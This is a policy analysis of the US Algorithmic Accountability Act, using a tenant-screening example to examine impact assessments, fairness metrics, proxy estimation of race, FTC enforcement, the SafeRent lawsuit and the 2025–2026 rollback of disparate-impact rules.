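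Most of the information about data would have to come from the vendor. The record under paragraph (7) would show where the data came from, under what licence, who labelled them, and whether the people concerned had consented to this use. It would also give the developers' reasons for choosing those data, the alternatives they explored, and how well the data represent the people the landlord will judge. That last item is a likely weak point for a tenant score, because a system trained on past tenants has no data on whether the applicants whom landlords turned away would have paid their rent.

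For privacy, the landlord would follow federal standards such as NIST's. It would check whether it collects more data than it needs, how long it keeps applications and decisions, and how it secures them. Paragraph (3) mentions several technical protections, including differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to results to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's record is in the data. The landlord would also have to consider later effects, such as those of passing scores to other landlords. Paragraph (4) would add tests of how accurate the system is and whether it performs differently for different groups of people, before launch and during use.

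The training duty covers harms that experts, including journalists and academics, have already documented in similar systems. Staff who use a tenant score would presumably have to learn about the dispute over housing vouchers. Paragraph (6) would require a vendor that designed its score for new applicants to consider forbidding landlords to use it for lease renewals. The development records in paragraph (10) could be very useful for tracing problems. If rejections of older applicants jumped in March, a dated record would show which update the vendor had released in February.

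### Consulting staff and outsiders

Section 3(b)(1)(G) would require the landlord to "meaningfully consult" people inside the company, such as employees and ethics teams, and independent outsiders, such as technology experts and advocates for the groups affected. It could design the procedure with them, commission an independent audit or ask for comments. It would have to record the contacts and dates, any contract or payment between the parties, the material shown to those consulted, and their recommendations. If a tenants' union advised leaving out dismissed eviction cases and the landlord kept them in, the landlord would also have to record why.

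The company would have considerable choice over whom to consult. The groups listed in section 3(b)(1)(G) are examples, so on a literal reading the landlord could consult its own compliance staff and one paid statistician without hearing from any tenant. Payment doesn't seem to disqualify an adviser, since the bill calls for companies to record it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a stronger arrangement, in which an agency would require significant public consultation with the people a system might affect.

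Even so, the bill would go further than the European Union's AI Act by creating a duty to involve the people affected. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) found that the European law contains no specific duty to do so, and leaves open how to identify affected groups and what entitles an organisation to represent them. The bill leaves those questions open too, but the FTC could answer them in the guides to meaningful consultation that section 7(a)(1) would require it to publish.

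A company could carry out the whole assessment itself, because an independent audit would be only one way of consulting. The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* criticised a 2022 privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, after its drafters removed a requirement for outside assessors. It argued that relying on companies' good faith moves the law "from enforcement to encouragement", a phrase from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst. The article is favourable to Clarke's 2022 bill, but the 2023 text is open to much the same criticism.

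### Rights a company would examine but not have to grant

Paragraph (8) would require less than its opening words, "Evaluate the rights of consumers", suggest. The landlord would assess how far it tells applicants about the score, lets them opt out of it, and lets them contest, correct or appeal a decision. If it offered no appeal, it could comply with that part of the paragraph by writing "none".

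The landlord would also assess what it explains to applicants, including which factors would have changed the result. A useful explanation might be that an applicant would have passed with another $200 a month in income. The file would list complaints, appeals and opt-out requests, what the landlord did about them, and which other companies receive the results.

The 2023 text gives individuals no right to recourse, although a table in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) lists the proposed Act among laws that "give individuals the right to recourse". The sponsors' explanation of the 2022 version also refers only to evaluating the degree to which a consumer may appeal. By contrast, California's privacy law includes a right to opt out of automated decision systems, according to The Nexus of Privacy, and Clarke's separate *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* has a section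 headed "Human alternatives and other protections".

The FTC probably could not add a general right of appeal through paragraph (13), which covers only further "study or evaluation". But the duty to remedy harm might lead to a right of appeal in particular cases. For example, an applicant might lose a flat because the score confuses her with a namesake who was evicted. If the landlord's assessment showed that such mix-ups were likely, the landlord would have to attempt a remedy. The obvious one is to let people correct the record, but the landlord could instead choose another, such as checking dates of birth as well as names.

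### The duty to attempt a remedy

Section 3(b)(1)(H) would require a company to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate, in a timely manner" any likely material harm from its decision process that has "legal or similarly significant effects on a consumer's life". Paragraph (9) is broader and would require the company to identify any likely material harm. If a landlord's new procedure made some applicants wait an extra week for an answer, the landlord might have to document the delay but not shorten it. Losing a home because of a false eviction record would clearly meet the stricter test in section 3.

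The word "or" lets the company reduce a harm without ending it, and "attempt" suggests that a company could make an honest effort and fail without breaking the law. Doing nothing would still be a violation. The 2019 bill required companies to "reasonably address" the results of their assessments. MacCarthy (2019), in *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, thought the meaning of that phrase was probably the most important question the bill left open. He wrote that the FTC could have decided that the only reasonable response to job advertisements aimed at men was to give women about the same chance of seeing them. A duty to attempt would be harder to interpret as requiring a particular result like that.

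If a company leaves a likely material harm in place, Section 4(a)(9)(C) would require it to document the harm and its reasons, including the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies inaction and why no other means would serve that interest. American courts require a compelling interest when a government classifies people by race, and governments seldom have one. Under the usual analysis of unintentional discrimination, as MacCarthy describes it, a policy with unequal effects need only serve a valid purpose that no alternative would achieve with less disparity. The bill's wording is stricter and covers any likely material harm, whether or not it falls on a particular group.

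The requirement is still to give an explanation. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends substantive commitments instead of procedural ones, drawing partly on California's environmental legislation. Its proposed criteria include a search for less discriminatory alternatives, such as predicting a different outcome or using other data. To show why "other means" would not work, a company would need to make a similar search, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to adopt any alternative it finds. The list in paragraph (9) also opens with "such as by", so a company could argue that even the written justification is only one example of how to assess remedies. The FTC's rules could prevent that argument by making the justification mandatory.

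The bill gives two examples of an acceptable reason. One is that the remedy would break civil rights or other laws, and the other is "an equal, zero-sum trade-off" between consumers. The second could excuse a great deal, because if a landlord has ten vacant flats and 40 applicants, any correction that admits one person shuts out another. The same is true of jobs and university places. The word "equal" should limit the excuse. Correcting a false eviction record, for example, does more than pass an equal loss to someone else, because the flat goes to the applicant who better meets the landlord's own criteria.

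### When only withdrawal would work

Suppose the landlord finds that the score greatly overstates the risk of renting to voucher holders, that removing credit history makes the score useless, and that the vendor can't get reliable data on vouchers. Then the only way to end the harm is to stop using the score.

Section 4(a)(9)(B) includes "removing the system or process from the market or terminating its development" among the steps a company might document, but the bill probably would not make withdrawal a general duty. A company can always withdraw a product, so if it had to do so whenever other remedies failed, no serious harm could lawfully remain, leaving the company little to justify under section 4(a)(9)(C).

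A stricter reading would require withdrawal unless the company could name a compelling interest. Revenue probably would not qualify, since both of the bill's examples of such interests concern other people's interests or conflicts with the law. But the bill sets no express consequence for a poor reason, and the summary report need not include the reason. The FTC might write the stricter reading into its rules, but a company could fairly argue that a duty to attempt and a duty to document do not amount to a ban.

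Companies sometimes withdraw a system even without such a law. MacCarthy describes how Amazon trained a tool on its past records to pick promising software engineers, then found that it disproportionately rejected women. Amazon fixed some of the causes but could not fix others, and abandoned the tool. He attributes this decision to the company's awareness of the legal risk under existing sex discrimination law. The bill would have required Amazon to record its tests and its decision to stop, but the reason for stopping came from a law that forbids the discrimination itself.

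Withdrawing the score might also leave applicants worse off, because the landlord would have to choose tenants some other way. If its managers had treated voucher holders even more harshly than the score does, that would be a legitimate reason to keep the score while improving it.

### The comparison with human decisions

In 2019, the Center for Data Innovation objected mainly to treating automated decisions more strictly than human ones, warning that this would stigmatise AI and discourage its use. *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, raises a related question about any biased algorithm, "as opposed to what?" Unless the algorithm's decisions are compared with human ones, nobody can know whether it has improved matters.

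The bill has included such a comparison since 2022. Mökander and colleagues praised it, noting that prejudice and circumstance affect human judgment too, and that automated systems can lead to fairer decisions when companies use them properly. Paragraph (1) therefore largely answers Hyperdimensional's question, at least for new processes.

The comparison would often be uneven, though, because the landlord would have to test the new procedure but report only the failures it already knew about in the old one. If its managers had wrongly rejected 12 of every 100 reliable applicants and nobody had counted, the landlord could truthfully report no known problem. Tests might then show that the new procedure wrongly rejects 8, and it would look worse than the old one because only its errors had been measured. The FTC could reduce this problem by asking companies to test a sample of past human decisions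 where they have the records.

The requirement also applies only to a new process, although the sponsors' 2023 summary stresses that the bill covers decisions companies have already automated. A landlord that had used a score since 2015, for example, would not have to reconstruct what its managers did before then.

Even a perfect comparison would not fully answer the objection. The landlord would have to try to reduce the 8 wrongful rejections, although the bill would never have required it to reduce the 12. *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (Castro, 2023), a later report from the Center for Data Innovation, counts any additional obligation on firms that use AI as a penalty. No comparison can answer that version of the objection, because writing the comparison is itself an additional obligation. The bill would treat automated systems more fairly than its critics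 feared in 2019, but it would still place a greater burden on a company that automates a decision than on one that leaves it to staff.

### Software that keeps changing

The Center also objected that the 2019 bill did not suit the way companies make software. Developers release test versions, fix small faults and add functions, often without a clear point when the product is finished. Companies could not feasibly do a new assessment for every minor update, and the Center found no guidance in the bill on how to fit assessments into software development. According to MacCarthy, the 2019 text required an assessment before a new system went into use and left the FTC to decide how often companies should assess existing ones.

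The bill defines an impact assessment as "ongoing study and evaluation", so a company would keep one assessment up to date as the system changed. Mökander and colleagues welcomed the combination of study before and after launch because automated systems can change how they reach decisions over time. Section 3(b)(2) would require the FTC to consider that some tests are possible only at certain stages of development, and would let it set different requirements for different stages.

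Section 3(b)(1)(E) would also require a summary report before a company deploys any new system or process, but the bill does not explain when an updated system becomes a new one. A vendor might release 39 trivial updates in a year and one that replaces the entire statistical model. If every update counted as a new system, the vendor would have to file a report before each of the 40 releases. If none did, it could replace the model without telling the FTC until its next annual report.

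The FTC would need a test based on results to decide when an updated system counts as new. It could, for example, have the vendor run 10,000 past applications through the old and new versions. If 12 applicants got a different result, a note in the file might be enough, but if 900 did, the agency could reasonably treat the system as new. The test could still miss important changes, such as when all 12 applicants are wheelchair users.

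### "To the extent possible"

All thirteen requirements apply only "to the extent possible", and the FTC would determine how they apply to each company. The duty to consult is separately qualified by "to the extent possible", but with no reference to the FTC. Mökander and colleagues warned that frequent use of such qualifiers risks weakening the legislation, and gave consultation as their example. They accepted that Congress often leaves details to an agency, but objected to vagueness where the bill did not leave the details to the FTC.

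The sponsors had a practical reason for the phrase. The explanation of the 2022 bill from the Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin says that there are "not yet settled norms or standards on what is 'good enough'", and that some companies can't meet some of the requirements. For instance, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score résumés can't document the text its maker trained it on, so without some allowance the employer would inevitably break the law. Hyperdimensional adds that most businesses are poorly equipped to study how a language model's biases would show up across many different uses.

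In return for that allowance, paragraph (12) would require a company to record each requirement it "attempted" but found infeasible, and to give its reasons. On a plain reading, a company that never tried could not use this paragraph as an excuse. The bill gives four examples of acceptable reasons: the company lacks information about someone else's system, it lacks information about how customers use its own, the demographic data are too sensitive to collect, or it lacks the technical capability. Cost is not among them, although a company might describe a small budget as a lack of capability. Under paragraph (11), the company would also list tools or data that would have helped. Baldwin's office expected those lists to identify resources that the government might need to provide.

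"Possible" is also a fairly strict word. The 2019 bill required outside consultation only "if reasonably possible", and the newer text drops "reasonably". Testing a score on 50,000 old applications may be expensive and tedious, but it is possible. For most of the list, then, the qualifier seems necessary and its safeguard tolerable, provided the FTC reads the explanations and challenges the weak ones.

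The safeguard works less well for consultation. Paragraph (12) covers failures to meet paragraphs (1) to (11), but the duty to consult is in section 3(b)(1)(G). Paragraph (2) only requires a company to describe "any consultation" it held. A landlord that consulted nobody could arguably satisfy paragraph (2) with an empty list, and would then not have to explain under paragraph (12) why it consulted nobody. This seems to be a drafting accident, and it remains in the 2025 Senate bill. The FTC could fix it by requiring companies to state whom they tried to consult and why any attempt failed.

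## How performance and bias would be tested, and how far the tests would be standardised

Section 4(a)(4) of the Senate text would require a company to describe "what is deemed successful performance" in its performance tests, and the company could choose the definition. A landlord might call a tenant screen successful if few approved tenants miss their rent, if few face eviction, or if flats stand empty for fewer days. The choice affects who gets a flat, because a landlord worried about empty flats will take more risks on applicants than one worried about unpaid rent.

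Before launch, the landlord would test the screen. The bill suggests using benchmark datasets, which are standard collections of cases with known answers, and representative examples from the company's own records. The landlord might run the screen on 5,000 former tenants and check the scores against their payment records. Once the screen was in use, the landlord would measure its performance again and compare the two results. If 6% of approved tenants missed rent in the test and 11% did so in the first year, there would be reason to investigate. The vendor might have fitted the screen too closely to old records, or a large local employer might have closed.

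Comparing a system's test results with its results in use might also catch cheating. Mökander and colleagues cite research showing that algorithms designed to discriminate can pass standard fairness audits. A developer could, for instance, build software that behaves well only on inputs resembling test cases, so that its results on real applicants would differ from its test results.

A company could skip the test before launch, or the review during use, if it explained why. It could skip the comparison only if it explained why this "was not possible". Read literally, these rules would let the landlord launch an untested screening system and give lack of time as the reason. But the bill's paragraph begins with a general duty to "perform ongoing testing and evaluation", which weighs against that reading, and the FTC could rule it out.

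### Differences between groups

The landlord would also evaluate any differences in performance associated with race, colour, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, and the FTC could add other characteristics. The evaluation would include combinations of these characteristics, but it would be limited to characteristics "for which the covered entity has information".

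Testing combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age, matters because totals can hide differences between groups. Suppose a system screens 100 each of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. It approves 80 of the younger men, 60 of the older men, 60 of the younger women and 80 of the older women. Men and women both have an approval rate of 70%, and so do younger and older applicants. The lower rate for older men and younger women appears only when the results are broken down by sex and age together.

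No company could test every combination of the ten listed characteristics. Even if each had only two values, there would be 1,024 groups, and a landlord with 5,000 applicants would have fewer than five people in the average group. Small groups also give unreliable results. If a screen approves 70% of a group in the long run, it could easily approve anywhere from 10 to 18 of 20 applicants from that group by chance. The landlord would therefore have to choose which groups to examine. The bill sets no minimum group size, but section 4(a)(4)(F) would require the landlord to record the choice and the reasons for it.

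### Estimating characteristics that nobody recorded

Many landlords never ask applicants about their race. The bill allows for this by requiring companies to document how they identified people's characteristics, "such as through the use of proxy data, including ZIP Codes". Proxy data is recorded information that stands in for something unrecorded. If 70% of the people in a ZIP code (a US postal area) are Black, an analyst can give each applicant from that area a 70% chance of being Black. These estimates will be wrong about many individuals but may still be useful across thousands of applications.

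A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone is either Black or white, and that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. The method multiplies 0.4 by 3 to get 1.2, and 0.6 by 1 to get 0.6. Her estimated chance of being Black is 1.2 divided by the total of 1.8, or 67%.

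The FTC, which would enforce the bill, criticised the method in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, from August 2026. The statement calls such methods "dodgy" and repeats a criticism that BISG has "high error rates for racial minorities". This is a hostile account, since the FTC was explaining why it would no longer bring cases that depend on such evidence. But the weakness is real, because the method will tend to misjudge the race of a Black applicant who has a surname common among white people and lives in a mostly white suburb.

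Such errors usually make a difference look smaller. If the true approval rates of two equally large groups are 76% and 62%, and the proxy assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 73.2% and 64.8%, which shrinks the gap from 14 points to 8.4. Errors that are not random can exaggerate a gap. If the Black applicants whom the proxy mistakes for white are mostly the richer ones, whom the screen tends to approve, the measured approval rate for Black applicants will be lower than the true rate. A landlord could check its proxy against a sample of applicants who volunteered their race, but the bill does not expressly require this.

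### Equal errors and unequal approvals

Even with perfect data, the landlord would have to decide which differences count as bias. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In Group A, 800 would pay their rent reliably, and in Group B, 600 would. In both groups, the landlord's screen approves 90% of the reliable applicants and 20% of the unreliable ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
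| Reliable applicants approved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Unreliable applicants approved | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All applicants approved | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
| Reliable share of those approved | 720 of 760 (94.7%) | 540 of 620 (87.1%) |

Three people could describe the same 2,000 decisions correctly and still disagree about whether the screen is biased. If the landlord compares error rates, it will report that the screen treats the groups alike. An advocate for Group B could object that the group's members are 14 percentage points less likely to get a flat. The landlord's accountant could reply that the screen is, if anything, too generous to Group B, because 12.9% of its approved applicants are unreliable, compared with 5.3% in Group A.

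The disagreement arises because the groups have different base rates, or shares of people who would pay reliably. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of reliable applicants approved, and *f* the share of unreliable applicants approved. The approval rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The odds that an approved applicant is reliable are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *t*/*f*. The ratio *t*/*f* is 4.5 for both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4 for Group A and 1.5 for Group B, so the odds are 18 to 1 in Group A and 6.75 to 1 in Group B.

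The landlord could equalise a different measure, but only by making the error rates unequal. To approve 76% of Group B, it would have to accept another 140 people. Even if these included all 60 reliable applicants whom the screen had rejected, the other 80 would be unreliable. The screen would then approve 40% of Group B's unreliable applicants, twice the rate for Group A. To make approved applicants equally reliable in both groups, while still approving 540 reliable people from Group B, the landlord could accept only 30 unreliable ones, and Group B's approval rate would fall to 57%.

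When base rates differ, no screen that approves anyone can equalise approval rates, error rates and the reliability of those approved at once, though it can sometimes equalise two of the three. A perfect screen would make no errors in either group, and everyone it approved would be reliable, but it would approve 80% of Group A and 60% of Group B. A screen that approved people by coin toss would have equal approval and error rates, but 80% of those it approved in Group A would be reliable and only 60% in Group B. Mökander and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg for the related point that common definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive in all but the most trivial problems.

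In practice, the landlord could not fill in the whole table from its own records, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have paid. It would know the approval rates and how many approved tenants paid, which differ between the groups, but it would have to estimate the error rates, the only figures that match. It could do this by accepting a small random sample of the applicants the screen would reject and seeing how they pay, though few landlords would volunteer to do so.

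### No metric and no pass mark

The bill does not choose among these measures, limit the difference between groups or set a pass mark. Neither the 14-point gap nor a gap of 40 points would by itself violate it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits, which should end in a definite result such as a pass or a fail, from impact assessments, which typically produce an open-ended list of risks. The bill's testing requirement is open-ended in the same way.

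US employment practice does have a rough threshold, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests a problem. Group B's rate is 82% of Group A's, so the screen would narrowly pass. If it approved 20 fewer people from Group B, it would fail. The rule is easy to apply, but it compares only approval rates and doesn't measure whether the screen's decisions are correct.

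There is a good case for leaving the choice open. In *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described two housing authorities that both want to prevent evictions. One tries to minimise the number of families evicted. The other gives as much help as it can to the family most at risk, then moves on to the next until the money runs out. The two systems can help very different people even if neither makes a mistake. The Center concluded that auditing against one fixed notion of fairness makes no sense.

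Mökander and colleagues thought the 2022 version sought both equal treatment and equal outcomes, which they considered hardly achievable. They cited a co-sponsor's remark that consumers deserve "fair and equitable treatment". Their criticism applies more to the sponsors' rhetoric than to the text, which would require companies to evaluate differences but not to eliminate all of them. Their more serious complaint is that "performance" is unclear, so a company could choose a definition that hides discrimination. For example, a lender might report that it approves the same proportion of applicants from every group while giving some groups smaller loans.

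The bill would partly guard against this by requiring the company to put its metrics and its definition of success in the summary report. The FTC could then see that the lender had measured approvals and not loan sizes, but it still wouldn't have the figures for loan sizes. The FTC could solve much of this problem by asking for counts. The eight counts behind the first two rows of the table are enough to calculate every percentage in it, so a landlord would gain little by choosing a flattering one. For loans, the agency would also need amounts and interest rates.

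Mökander and colleagues warned that companies might also stop collecting information about race or disability so that they had nothing to compare. Section 4(a)(4)(E) gives them a reason to do so, because the duty covers only characteristics about which the company has information. A landlord with no information about race could argue that the duty to test for racial differences never applied. It might then not need the excuse, in section 4(a)(12)(C), that demographic data are too sensitive to collect.

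Because the bill refers to proxies, a landlord whose form does not ask about race arguably still "has information" about it. The landlord can hardly choose tenants without learning their names and addresses, which can be used to estimate race. This is an inference, because the bill does not say that companies must use proxies when direct data are missing. Proxies would also be little help in testing for bias by disability or religion. The FTC could close most of the gap by requiring companies to estimate missing characteristics when a reasonable method exists, and to provide an explanation when none does.

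### Who would standardise the tests

The FTC would have the power to make companies' tests much more alike than the statute itself does.

| What the standard would cover | Who would write it | Section | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for one type of decision or stage of development | The FTC, if it chose to | 3(b)(2)(B) | Binding |
| Format of summary reports | The FTC | 3(b)(1)(L) | Binding |
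| Documentation templates and other guidance | The FTC, after consulting NIST, standards bodies and others | 7(a)(1) | Advisory |
| Future standards and regulations | NIST, the White House science office and other federal agencies, using the reports they receive | 7(b)(3) | Depends on the agency |

Separate rules for each type of decision make sense because some outcomes are much easier to judge than others. A lender can usually find out within a few years whether a borrower repaid, but an employer and its managers may never agree on who was a good hire. The FTC could require lenders to count repaid and unpaid loans, and allow employers a looser measure.

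The bill would give NIST a smaller role in performance testing than in privacy, where companies would have to follow any relevant standards it had issued. The paragraph on performance mentions only "other standards", without naming a source.

The existing standards mostly describe how to organise the work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and advises organisations to measure bias and document the results, but it sets no acceptable level of bias. In 2021 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on bias in AI systems that describes several fairness metrics, and in 2025 they published guidance on AI impact assessments. IEEE also has a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. A company could use any of these to plan its tests and still not know whether a 14-point gap was too large. In 2024, Lam and colleagues found no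 consensus on how to perform audits and warned that auditors left to devise their own methods would produce work of inconsistent quality. Politics may also affect NIST's advice, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

Section 3(b)(2)(A)(iv) of the bill would have the FTC weigh the benefits of standardised reports, which it could compare, against those of "less-structured narrative reports", which allow more detail and flexibility. If the reports had a fixed field for each group's approval rate, a computer could pick out the 50 landlords with the largest gaps from 3,000 reports. But the figures alone could mislead, because one of those 50 might own mostly retirement housing and properly reject younger applicants. Purely narrative reports would make such an explanation easy to find, but someone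 at the FTC would have to read all 3,000.

The agency could ask for counts in fixed fields and a short explanation beside them. It could also vary the fields between companies and accept incomplete reports, as section 3(b)(2)(A)(v) allows for. Every report would have to be machine-readable, but that alone would not make the numbers comparable, because two landlords could enter 91% in the same "accuracy" field after measuring different things.

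### The SafeRent lawsuit

The sponsors' summary on the U.S. Senate website cites a tenant-screening lawsuit without naming it, but the allegations match *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, which two rental applicants and a community organisation filed in Massachusetts in May 2022. Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented them, says on its page *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* that the credit history in SafeRent's score included debts unrelated to renting. The firm cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The score also did not account for housing vouchers, which pay over 73% of the rent on average, so a voucher holder's old credit card debts may be a poor guide to whether the landlord gets paid.

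The bill's tests could have measured how much that omission mattered. SafeRent's customers could have compared the payment records of low-scoring voucher holders with those of high-scoring tenants without vouchers. If both groups paid equally well, the voucher holders' scores were too low. Voucher use is probably part of "socioeconomic status", and landlords usually know which tenants have vouchers.

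Fortune (2024) reported SafeRent's argument that it should not be liable because landlords made the final decision. The Justice Department supported the applicants on this point, and in July 2023 the judge let their claims proceed under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination. The parties then settled for $2.275 million, so no court decided whether the score discriminated. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts states that the settlement is not an admission of liability. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) describes a five-year term under which landlords requesting a score must certify that the applicant does not have a voucher. The bill would not have required this certification or any payment to the applicants.

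### The dispute over comparing groups

The applicants relied on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if the harm is unintended. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the theory to a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The NCSHA, which represents state housing finance agencies, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the theory also applies under the Fair Housing Act.

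President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order's main argument is that companies that fear such claims will consider race when making decisions, to avoid unequal results.

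Agencies then began to withdraw their disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programmes in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed to rescind its own rules. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that this would leave courts to decide when disparate-impact claims are valid without guidance from HUD's regulations. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the federal law on credit discrimination does not authorise such claims, according to the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings. The education department rescinded its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department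 rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar change at the health department. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule.

The FTC's decision matters most for the bill. In August 2026 its commissioners voted 2–0 to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims "in any context", though the agency will still bring cases of intentional discrimination in lending. It argued that it had never had authority over disparate impact, and that almost any policy affects different groups differently. It also agreed to relax obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers.

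Opponents have contested the changes. The advocacy group Free Press argues in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the credit law does give the FTC this authority. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit against the credit rule on 29 October. In September, fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

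The example of the two groups supports the FTC's point that a gap in approvals does not by itself prove a screen is unfair, because the 14-point gap arose even though the screen made errors at the same rates in both groups. But comparing groups is still necessary to find a screen that wrongly rejects 10% of reliable applicants in one group and 30% in another, and a landlord could use such a screen for years without intending any harm.

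The bill would require a company to measure differences in results between groups and try to reduce serious harms, but would not make it liable merely because its results differed. The company could leave a harm in place if fixing it would conflict with civil rights law. If Congress passed the bill, the FTC could no longer object that it lacked authority to require the tests. The constitutional objection would be weaker against measurement than against liability, because a landlord can count approvals by race without using race to choose a tenant. It would be stronger if the landlord responded to the results by setting a lower cut-off for one race.

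The present commissioners would have wide discretion. They could decline to require proxies, accept any metric a company proposed and leave out small groups. They could not drop the comparison of groups altogether, because section 4(a)(4)(E) would require it. The August statement does not bind the FTC, so later commissioners could write stricter rules.

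## What the government and the public would see, and how the rules would be enforced

If the landlord's tests showed that its screen approved 76% of Group A and 62% of Group B, the FTC would learn about the gap, but rejected applicants probably would not. Under the bill, the company would keep the full assessment and send part of it to the FTC, which would publish a smaller part on its website.

### From the company's file to the public website

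Section 5 of the U.S. Senate text lists the contents of the summary report, and section 6(b)(1)(D)(v) lists what the FTC must put in the public repository. The table shows whether some facts about the landlord's screen would reach the FTC and the public.

| Fact about the screen | Landlord's own file | Summary report to the FTC | Public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps to choose tenants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
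| Its data came from old rent ledgers | Yes | Yes | Yes, "to the extent possible" |
| The landlord measures success by missed rent | Yes | Yes | Type of measure, "to the extent possible" |
| Missed rent rose from 6% in tests to 11% in use | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| It approves 76% of Group A and 62% of Group B | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| It probably harms voucher holders, and the landlord has tried a remedy | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
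| The landlord's reason for leaving another harm in place | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| A tenants' union gave advice that the landlord rejected | Yes | The union's name, without its advice | Not listed |
| 140 applicants complained | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Applicants can appeal on a web page | Yes | Yes | Link to the page |

Section 5(4) would let the FTC add anything "essential for the purpose of consumer protection" to the summary report, and the number of complaints seems an obvious candidate. The FTC would also need to be precise about how companies report the gap between groups, because section 5(1)(E)(iii) requires only "an evaluation" of differential performance. Unless the FTC's format had a field for the figures, the landlord might report only that it had found "some variation".

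The FTC would also publish an annual report with "broad trends, aggregated statistics, and anonymized lessons learned". It might report that 400 of 3,000 landlords had found large differences between groups, but it would not name them. Section 7(b)(3) would give other federal agencies private access to the individual reports, so the housing department could read the landlord's. The stated purpose is to develop standards or regulations, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the department could use a report to open an investigation.

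A rejected rental applicant who looked up the landlord in the repository would learn that the landlord automates the decision, roughly what data it uses, and where to appeal, if it allows appeals. She might not learn whose software it uses, because section 6(b)(1)(C)(ii) leaves the FTC to consider "what information, if any" to publish about the specific systems inside a decision process. If the vendor was also a covered entity, it would have its own entry, but the two entries might not be linked.

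The bill says the repository is meant to inform consumers, let researchers and advocates study these systems, and ensure compliance. The listed items would inform consumers fairly well. Researchers could count the landlords that use credit history, which nobody can do now, but they could not find out which landlords' screening systems work badly for older applicants. Outsiders could check compliance only crudely, by noticing that a company known to use a score had no entry.

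The FTC could arguably publish the gap as well, since the repository must hold a subset of information "that includes" the listed items, which reads like a minimum. But the subset must be "limited", and the FTC must consider how to minimise "any potential commercial risk" to companies. The FTC's founding statute also bars it from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a landlord would surely argue that its test results qualify. Journalists who requested the summary reports under the Freedom of Information Act would face a similar exemption.

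### Publication and secrecy

The case for publishing more is that companies otherwise control what anyone knows about their systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University made this argument about generative AI in a July 2026 brief, summarised on its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page. It argued that disclosure laws can break up "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The argument applies at least as well to tenant screening, because a tenants' association that could compare landlords' results would not have to wait for the FTC to act on them.

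Companies usually reply that disclosure would destroy trade secrets. The AI company xAI told a federal court that a California law on training data would "eviscerate" the protection of such secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). But a rival could not build a tenant score from knowing that the existing one approves 62% of Group B. It would learn more from a list of the data sources, which the repository would include. The trade secret argument is therefore stronger against publishing that list than against disclosing the test results, which the bill would not make public.

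A better reason for withholding the results is that a company that feared publicity could test less thoroughly and still comply, because the bill would let it choose its measures and the groups it examines. A figure such as the 14-point gap can also mislead when it is given without context.

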